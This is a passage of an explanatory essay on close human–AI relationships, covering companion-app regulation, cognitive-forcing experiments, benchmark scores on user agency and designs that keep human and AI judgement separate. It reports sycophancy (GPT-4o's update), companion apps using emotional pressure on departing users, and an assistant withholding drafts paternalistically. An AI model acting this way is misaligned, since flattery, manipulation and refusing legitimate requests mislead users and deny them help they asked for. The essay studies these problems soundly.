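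Trials suggest that companions relieve loneliness for a few hours, but have not shown that the relief accumulates. That weakens the objection without fully answering it, because a few hours of relief can matter a great deal on a bad night. Supporters of the measures can also correctly reply that the law still allows adults to use companions. But the rules made platforms answerable for millions of characters and gave no clear test for dependence, so platforms had an obvious reason to close everything. Regulators could have reduced the harm with a clearer test and a longer transition. The measures require only that a provider announce a closure in advance, or promptly if it can't, and Doubao's users had 12 days' notice.

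Minors have lost access to more chatbots than the law bans. The law bans virtual partners and relatives for minors, but a 15-year-old may still use a friendly chatbot that is neither. Maoxiang offers minors only three tutors and a homework helper, so a lonely teenager loses a chatbot to confide in as well as a virtual boyfriend. This may still be the right choice for companies that cannot reliably keep a chatbot friend from becoming a romantic partner, as long as the teenager has someone else to talk to.

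### Do reminders and time limits work?

Most people who love an AI companion already know it is an AI, so a pop-up reminding them would tell them nothing new. Evangeline Qi, who is 24, told Bloomberg about "my AI lover" while she was preparing to copy his memories to another platform.

The experimental evidence is indirect but consistent with this. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI, and still felt sadder each week when conversations ended. Cheng and colleagues found that labeling advice as coming from an AI made people trust it less but did not reduce its influence on them. Neither study tested repeated reminders on people with a long-standing bond. Reminders that a companion is a machine could also worsen the loneliness of someone who turned to it because no one else was awake.

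The best reply is that a reminder could say something more useful. After a month with a warm model, Kirk's participants were somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, which a reminder could try to correct. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who knew that a chatbot might be flattering them went wrong much less often. Unlike "this is an AI", the reminder "this chatbot tends to agree with you" gives users a reason to check its advice.

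The two-hour reminder depends on continuous use, so someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes 15 times a day may never see it, despite spending five hours a day with the companion. The reminder also doesn't require users to stop.

China's limits on gaming are a reason not to assume that firmer limits change what people do. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues analysed billions of hours of play for a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had become less common. Their data did not separate children from adults, so they could have missed a fall among children, and China tightened the limits in 2021.

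Yao Rong, a professor of education in Shanghai, told Zhong's newspaper that pop-ups and a mode for minors do not by themselves prove that a platform has done its duty. He said it also matters whether the design gets users to talk longer and deepens their dependence. The rule on leaving is the easiest part of this to check, because outsiders can repeat De Freitas and colleagues' farewell test. Talkie had one of the two highest rates of emotional pressure in that test. It is the international version of Xingye, one of the apps Doubao's users have been moving to.

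## Designs that keep human and AI judgement separate

Rules like China's try to stop companies from deepening dependence. Designers can also keep the user's judgement separate enough from the AI's that each can catch the other's mistakes. Suppose a doctor and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 4 questions, and exactly one is wrong on about 32. Their disagreement on those 32 shows which answers to recheck. If rechecking always finds the right answer, only the 4 or so shared mistakes remain.

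If the doctor copies the AI instead, both are wrong on the same 20 questions. They never disagree, so nobody has a reason to check. If the doctor copies it on half the questions, the result is in between, with 12 shared mistakes and 16 disagreements.

Keeping human and AI judgement separate creates extra work, because somebody has to re-examine a third of the questions. It also doesn't guarantee that the human and the AI will make independent errors. A doctor who learned from the same textbooks that developers used to train the AI may make the same mistakes without ever seeing its answers.

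### Making people think first

The most direct way to keep the two judgements separate is to have the person answer before the AI does. This is one form of cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts someone about to settle on the first answer that comes to mind. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) applied it to AI advice. In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. They received suggestions from a simulated AI that was right three times out of four. In some versions, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds, or had to click a button to see the suggestion.

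When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the wrong ingredient it had named 64% of the time. Cognitive forcing cut this to 48%, and people found the right ingredient 27% of the time instead of 8%. People working without any AI found it 49% of the time, so cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Across all the questions, forcing made no significant difference (57% correct against 56%). Since it helped when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that it slightly hurt accuracy when the AI was right, presumably because people overruled some good advice. The three kinds of forcing worked about equally well, so it is unclear whether committing to an answer is any better than waiting.

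When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy hard thinking gained the most from cognitive forcing, but even they preferred to get the answer at once. If a company let its users choose between a version with cognitive forcing and one that gives the answer at once, it would probably end up selling the second, which protects their judgement less.

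Friction may be easier to accept if it ends as soon as the person has done some thinking. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a writing assistant that discussed the topic from the start but did not draft text until the user had written a position and one supporting claim. The 398 participants each wrote an essay about the four-day working week with this assistant, another kind or none. They then worked without AI help to find errors in eight AI-written passages on the same subject.

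People with the locked assistant spent about five minutes longer writing and five minutes less checking than people with an ordinary chatbot, so the total time was the same. Text copied from the AI made up 27% of their essays, compared with 47% in the chatbot group. They reported more effort but no more frustration. They were no better at noticing that a passage was flawed. When they did notice, they identified the type of error correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% in the chatbot group, but the difference in correct identifications across all the flawed passages was not significant.

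Some of this may be due to how the assistant behaved rather than to the lock. Until the drafting tool unlocked, the assistant acted as a tutor, which the ordinary chatbot never did, and fewer than half of the people who unlocked the tool used it. Su and colleagues gave another group the same tutor with a lock that opened on a timer. That group spent as long writing as the group that had to earn access and reported about as much effort, though it spent three minutes longer checking. But the researchers recruited the timer group separately, and a software fault kept 14 of its 94 members from getting the drafting tool on schedule. The study is therefore a weak test of whether earning access is better than waiting for it.

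Making people work harder to use a chatbot does not ensure that they form their own judgement. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people try six obstacles. One required users to write a tentative answer before the chatbot replied, while another showed the reply only while they held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys. All six obstacles increased the workload and the time taken, and made people feel more strongly that the text was theirs. Holding down four keys stops people from copying the reply but doesn't make them form a view, so a feeling of ownership is poor evidence that people have thought for themselves.

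AI agents often show a plan before they carry it out, so designers can also question users at that point. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people, who were given AI-written plans and drafts, some with a planted error. People who had to pick out the assumptions behind a plan were the least likely to let an error through. They did significantly better than people who had to say what would happen if one step changed, but not significantly better than people who got no questions. Users still rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so designers who relied on user ratings would again have chosen the less effective version.

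Other results are equally mixed. *Drag or Traction* (2026) found that some designers who used AI for ideas described friction as "liberating", while others saw it only as an obstacle. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which cognitive forcing made people more inclined to follow a machine, and notes that doctors can tire of alerts and stop paying attention to them.

People also move towards the AI's view after they have formed their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave the AI's estimate about half the weight in their final answer. An expert who would have estimated 30% alone but saw an AI estimate of 50% would typically settle near 40%. This can be sensible, because the average of two equally accurate estimates with independent errors tends to be more accurate than either. But the final answer hides the 20-point gap, which was the sign that somebody should look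 again. A hospital that wants the benefit of both judgements should record the expert's first estimate as well as the final one.

### Giving the AI a separate job

Delays and warnings are of limited use when a person's main job is to correct a machine that is usually right, because few people can stay alert for rare errors. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) therefore recommends changing who does what. One of the paper's examples of how its proposals would fit together is NarxCare, a system that uses records of the medicines a patient has bought to predict whether she may be addicted to opioid painkillers. Suppose a woman needs opioids after an operation, but her score is high because she also bought painkillers for her sick dog. Her doctor sees the score before he examines her. He has a strong reason to refuse her the opioids, because doctors who prescribe more than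 the system advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences.

Buijsman and colleagues favour an approach in which the doctor examines the patient and reaches a view without seeing the score, while the system analyses the patient's records separately. They cite a Swedish study of breast cancer screening in which one radiologist and one AI system read the scans independently, and the patient went on to further tests if either raised a concern. This saved the work of a second radiologist and found more cancers.

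If each judge had the 20% error rate of the opening example, acting whenever either is worried would miss only 4% of cancers but send 36% of healthy patients for tests. This matters less in real screening, where error rates are far lower and a further scan is a modest harm compared with a missed cancer. But under the same rule, a high score alone could deny treatment to the woman in pain. If her doctor and the system disagree, the doctor should instead talk with her or bring in a second doctor.

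Buijsman and colleagues also want systems to supply "defeaters", information that gives a user reason to doubt the output. The software could point out that a vet had issued some of the prescriptions, which would explain the high score. It could also warn the doctor when a patient's history is unlike those the developers used to build the system, since AI is generally less reliable on unusual cases. They acknowledge that evidence for defeaters is still lacking. Such warnings would also have to be rare enough for doctors to keep reading them.

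Over the years, the doctor might adopt the system's suspicions as his own. In a 2023 experiment that Buijsman and colleagues describe, people wrote about social media with an AI assistant biased for or against it, and the opinions they later gave shifted toward the assistant's bias. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues recommend adding friction that prompts people to reflect. For example, every few months the doctor might review the cases of patients he turned away and consider whether he would have done the same before the clinic had the system. Buijsman and colleagues also suggest that professionals regularly handle some cases without AI, to guard against the possible loss of skill reported in the Polish colonoscopy study. It is unknown whether this practice would help people notice an AI's failures.

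None of these designs will help the patient if her doctor can lose his licence for disagreeing with the AI's score. The people who run the system would have to make it safe for him to disagree, because changing the interface can't do that.

One of their recommendations is in tension with the others. They want AI systems to adapt to each user's values, so that people do not drift towards the values of the systems' makers. This is reasonable as long as the systems adapt only to values. A system can accept a doctor's view of how to weigh pain against the risk of addiction and still report the same facts to every doctor. If it adjusts the facts to suit the doctor, its judgement is no longer independent of the doctor's.

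### What developers ask of their models

Most people use a general assistant outside a clinic, so whether they get an independent view depends on how the developer trained the model. Anthropic set out the values it wants Claude to have in a constitution published in January 2026. The company rules out even white lies and asks Claude not to flatter people or encourage reliance that is against their interests. Its test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want a programming lesson. If someone leans on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it, but should also show that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

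OpenAI has similar rules in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. A model may sympathise with a user's reasons for an opinion but should not change its own position just to agree with her, and its answers to factual questions should not depend on how she words them. In effect, both rules forbid the model from copying the user's views. In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

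Such documents show what a company intends, but a model can depart far from those intentions, as GPT-4o did after its sycophantic update. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support a person's ability to shape her own future, sending each model 500 simulated messages per behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model marked every reply against a list of faults.

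| Behaviour | What the simulated user did | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Left out something the AI needed to know | 24.2% |
| Leaving values alone | Put an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Included one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Leaving big decisions to the user | Asked the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
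| Encouraging learning | Asked for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Keeping social boundaries | Proposed a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models had the best scores overall but the worst for leaving users' values alone. Newer models asked far more clarifying questions than most older ones, but they did not improve on every measure. The Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for keeping social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 3.5% for leaving big decisions to the user, and o3 scored 48.8%. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5, came out in the summer of 2025 and have since been replaced by stronger ones, so the scores are better evidence of how much these behaviours vary than of how today's assistants behave. Each test was also a single exchange, and the problems of close coupling usually take longer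 to develop.

A high score may not always be good. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may prefer a quick answer based on a guess to another question, and they warn developers not to use the scores as targets. The learning test is easy to defend, since the user asks for hints. The test on big decisions is harder to defend, because the user explains why she wants the AI to decide, for instance because she is under stress, and the AI loses marks if it does as she asks.

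In the same study, 468 people also scored a sample of the replies. They agreed with one another less than o3 agreed with their average score. Some may have scored carelessly, but the result also suggests that people disagree about what respecting a user's agency requires.

### An AI that is unsure what its user wants

Some researchers would change the goal an AI is trained to pursue, instead of listing good behaviours. In an assistance game, a person and an AI work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The AI must infer the goal from what she says and does, and it succeeds only if she gets what she wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, draws on this work to argue that plain obedience is a poor aim for AI, because people's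 wishes are often incomplete or conflicting.

An AI that tries to do what its user wants, but is uncertain what that is, has a reason to ask her. Suppose a personal agent is considering cancelling its user's dinner so that she can finish a report. It estimates a 60% chance that she would be glad, which it values at +10, and a 40% chance that she would be upset, which it values at −20. Cancelling without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, which is worse than doing nothing, at 0. If it asks, it cancels only when she agrees, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Even after subtracting 1 for the interruption, asking is the best choice, so the agent asks without needing an explicit rule to do so.

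By the same arithmetic, this protection can disappear as the agent becomes more certain. Once it is 98% sure that she would be glad, cancelling without asking is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 8.8, so it cancels without asking. An assistant with years of her messages will often be that sure, and sometimes it will be wrong. On this account, an AI consults its user less as it comes to know her better, which gives reason to doubt that close coupling will keep her involved. A designer could make the AI more cautious about its own estimates, but it would then interrupt her more often.

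Another difficulty is that the method treats her choices as evidence of what she wants. If months of suggestions from the agent have changed what she wants, the agent will partly be learning from its own influence. It could also mistake her beliefs about facts for her goals. The agent should defer to her about whether the dinner matters, but has no reason to do so about whether the restaurant is open.

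### Rewarding an AI for keeping options open

An AI could avoid guessing a person's goals by trying to leave her able to pursue many different ones. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in 2005 and called it empowerment. As Sturgeon and colleagues note, it is based on the mutual information between someone's actions and the future states of her surroundings. In symbols:

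*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *s* is her present situation, *A* is the action she takes and *S*′ is the situation that results. The mutual information *I* measures, in bits, how much an observer learns about the result from knowing her action. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose among her actions. Empowerment is therefore the most influence her choice could have over what happens next.

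Suppose she is at a bus station where four buses go to four different towns. Her choice of bus determines which town she reaches, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If roadworks divert the buses so that they serve only two towns, it falls to 1 bit. If every driver picks one of the four towns at random, it falls to zero, because she could still end up in any of them but her choice of bus doesn't affect which. An AI rewarded for her empowerment would try to get the normal routes running again, and it would not need to know where she was going.

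But the formula counts her options regardless of how much she values them. Four more buses to towns she will never visit would raise her empowerment to 3 bits. Moving to her sister's village, which has one bus a day, would reduce it, so the AI would have a reason to keep her at the station even if she wanted to move. It would oppose most commitments for the same reason, including marriages and mortgages, yet people often value their freedom because it lets them choose something and give up the alternatives.

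Her empowerment also includes her influence over other people. If she could choose which bus her husband takes as well as her own, her empowerment would double to 4 bits, and he would lose his own choice of bus.

A designer could count only the options a person cares about, but the AI would then have to learn what those are. Assistance games try to solve this problem. Empowerment is probably more useful as a warning. A sharp fall in a person's options, such as the loss of every bus but one, is worth asking her about even if she turns out to have wanted it.

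### Proposals for close but limited coupling

Several proposals from 2026 accept that people and AI will become close and try to set conditions on it. Chakraborty calls his version "conditional mutualism under governance". The term "mutualism" comes from ecology, where partnerships between species last only under certain conditions, such as when both gain and each can punish or leave a partner that exploits it. Licklider's fig tree and insect are an example. Chakraborty wants institutions to create similar conditions for people and AI, and sums up the aim in a formula:

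*J* = α*S* + β*U* + γ*R* + δ*D* − λ*C*

The quantity to maximise, *J*, combines safety (*S*), usefulness to both sides (*U*), reversibility (*R*) and the AI's freedom to develop (*D*), and subtracts conflict (*C*). The Greek letters are the weights on these terms. In computer simulations, moderate governance produced a stable relationship in which neither side dominated. Too little or too much governance led to domination, relationships stuck at a low level of benefit, or AI that could not develop.

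We can learn little about actual people from these results, because the simulations used no human data. The equations also include governance as a stabilising force, so its stabilising effect is unsurprising. Another weakness is that the measure of mutual benefit averages how well the AI's contribution meets the person's needs and how well hers meets the AI's. A relationship in which the AI gets all the data it needs and she gets nothing she needs would therefore score about 0.5 out of 1, although other terms in the formula might lower the score. Reversibility is the most useful item on the list for a designer. It could mean that a user can take back a delegated task or move her records elsewhere, and an outsider could test both.

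*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much closer coupling. An agent would follow a person over years through sensors, wearable devices and conversation, keep a memory that she can correct, and predict how she would respond to different kinds of help. It would choose a proportionate response within limits set by her consent, safety, reversibility and her control over the system. Ding and colleagues would judge success by what she can understand, decide and do over time, rather than by engagement or maximum automation. The agent might almost fully automate routine, low-risk tasks that can be undone. For learning, health and major decisions, it might explain, ask or call in another person.

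This measure of success is better than most that companies use now, since it would count lost skills as a failure even when the work got done. But it would require surveillance on a scale that no companion app has attempted. A model that predicts how a person will respond to each kind of help could also be used to manipulate her. Consent and user control protect her only if the company that runs the agent respects them, unless the model stays on her own device, which Ding and colleagues discuss as a direction for development.

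### Who decides when to withhold help

An AI that holds back an answer for the user's own good is paternalistic. Su and colleagues' assistant is a small-scale example. It refused to draft text until another program judged that the user had made a claim and supported it, and 9 of its 107 users never met the standard. Someone with dyslexia, or with a report due in an hour, may have good reason to want the draft first. Under Anthropic's test of what a person would endorse on reflection, the AI has to make a similar judgement, because people usually haven't done that reflection when they ask.

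Designers can answer that no arrangement is neutral, since a chatbot that always gives the answer at once also shapes how people think, whether or not anyone planned it. This is true, but it is a better reason to choose defaults carefully than to refuse a direct request. An assistant can suggest that the user try the problem first, then give her the answer if she still wants it. This protection is weak because she can skip the attempt every time, and experience with cognitive forcing suggests that many people would.

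A user could also choose to turn on the friction herself, as someone learning French might ask a friend not to speak English to her. The AI would then be following her own rule rather than overruling her. The people who most need such a rule may be the least likely to set one, though the same is true of other tools for self-control, such as savings plans and alarm clocks.

The objection is much weaker when a mistake would harm someone else. A hospital that makes radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's is protecting patients, and a radiologist who finds this tedious has no strong complaint. The same goes for judges, auditors and anyone else whose independent view other people rely on. Compulsory steps like this are therefore easier to justify at work than in an adult's private conversations.

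Ding and colleagues' opening example falls between the two. An older man has missed a dose of his medicine, and the agent has to work out whether he forgot, is confused, has side effects or has decided not to take it. A reminder is welcome if he forgot, but another one puts pressure on him if he has decided. A system with good data on his habits may guess correctly most of the time, but it could mistake an unusual decision for confusion. He needs a way to say no that the agent cannot treat as a symptom, and if there is real doubt about his capacity to decide, a doctor or someone he has chosen in advance should assess it.
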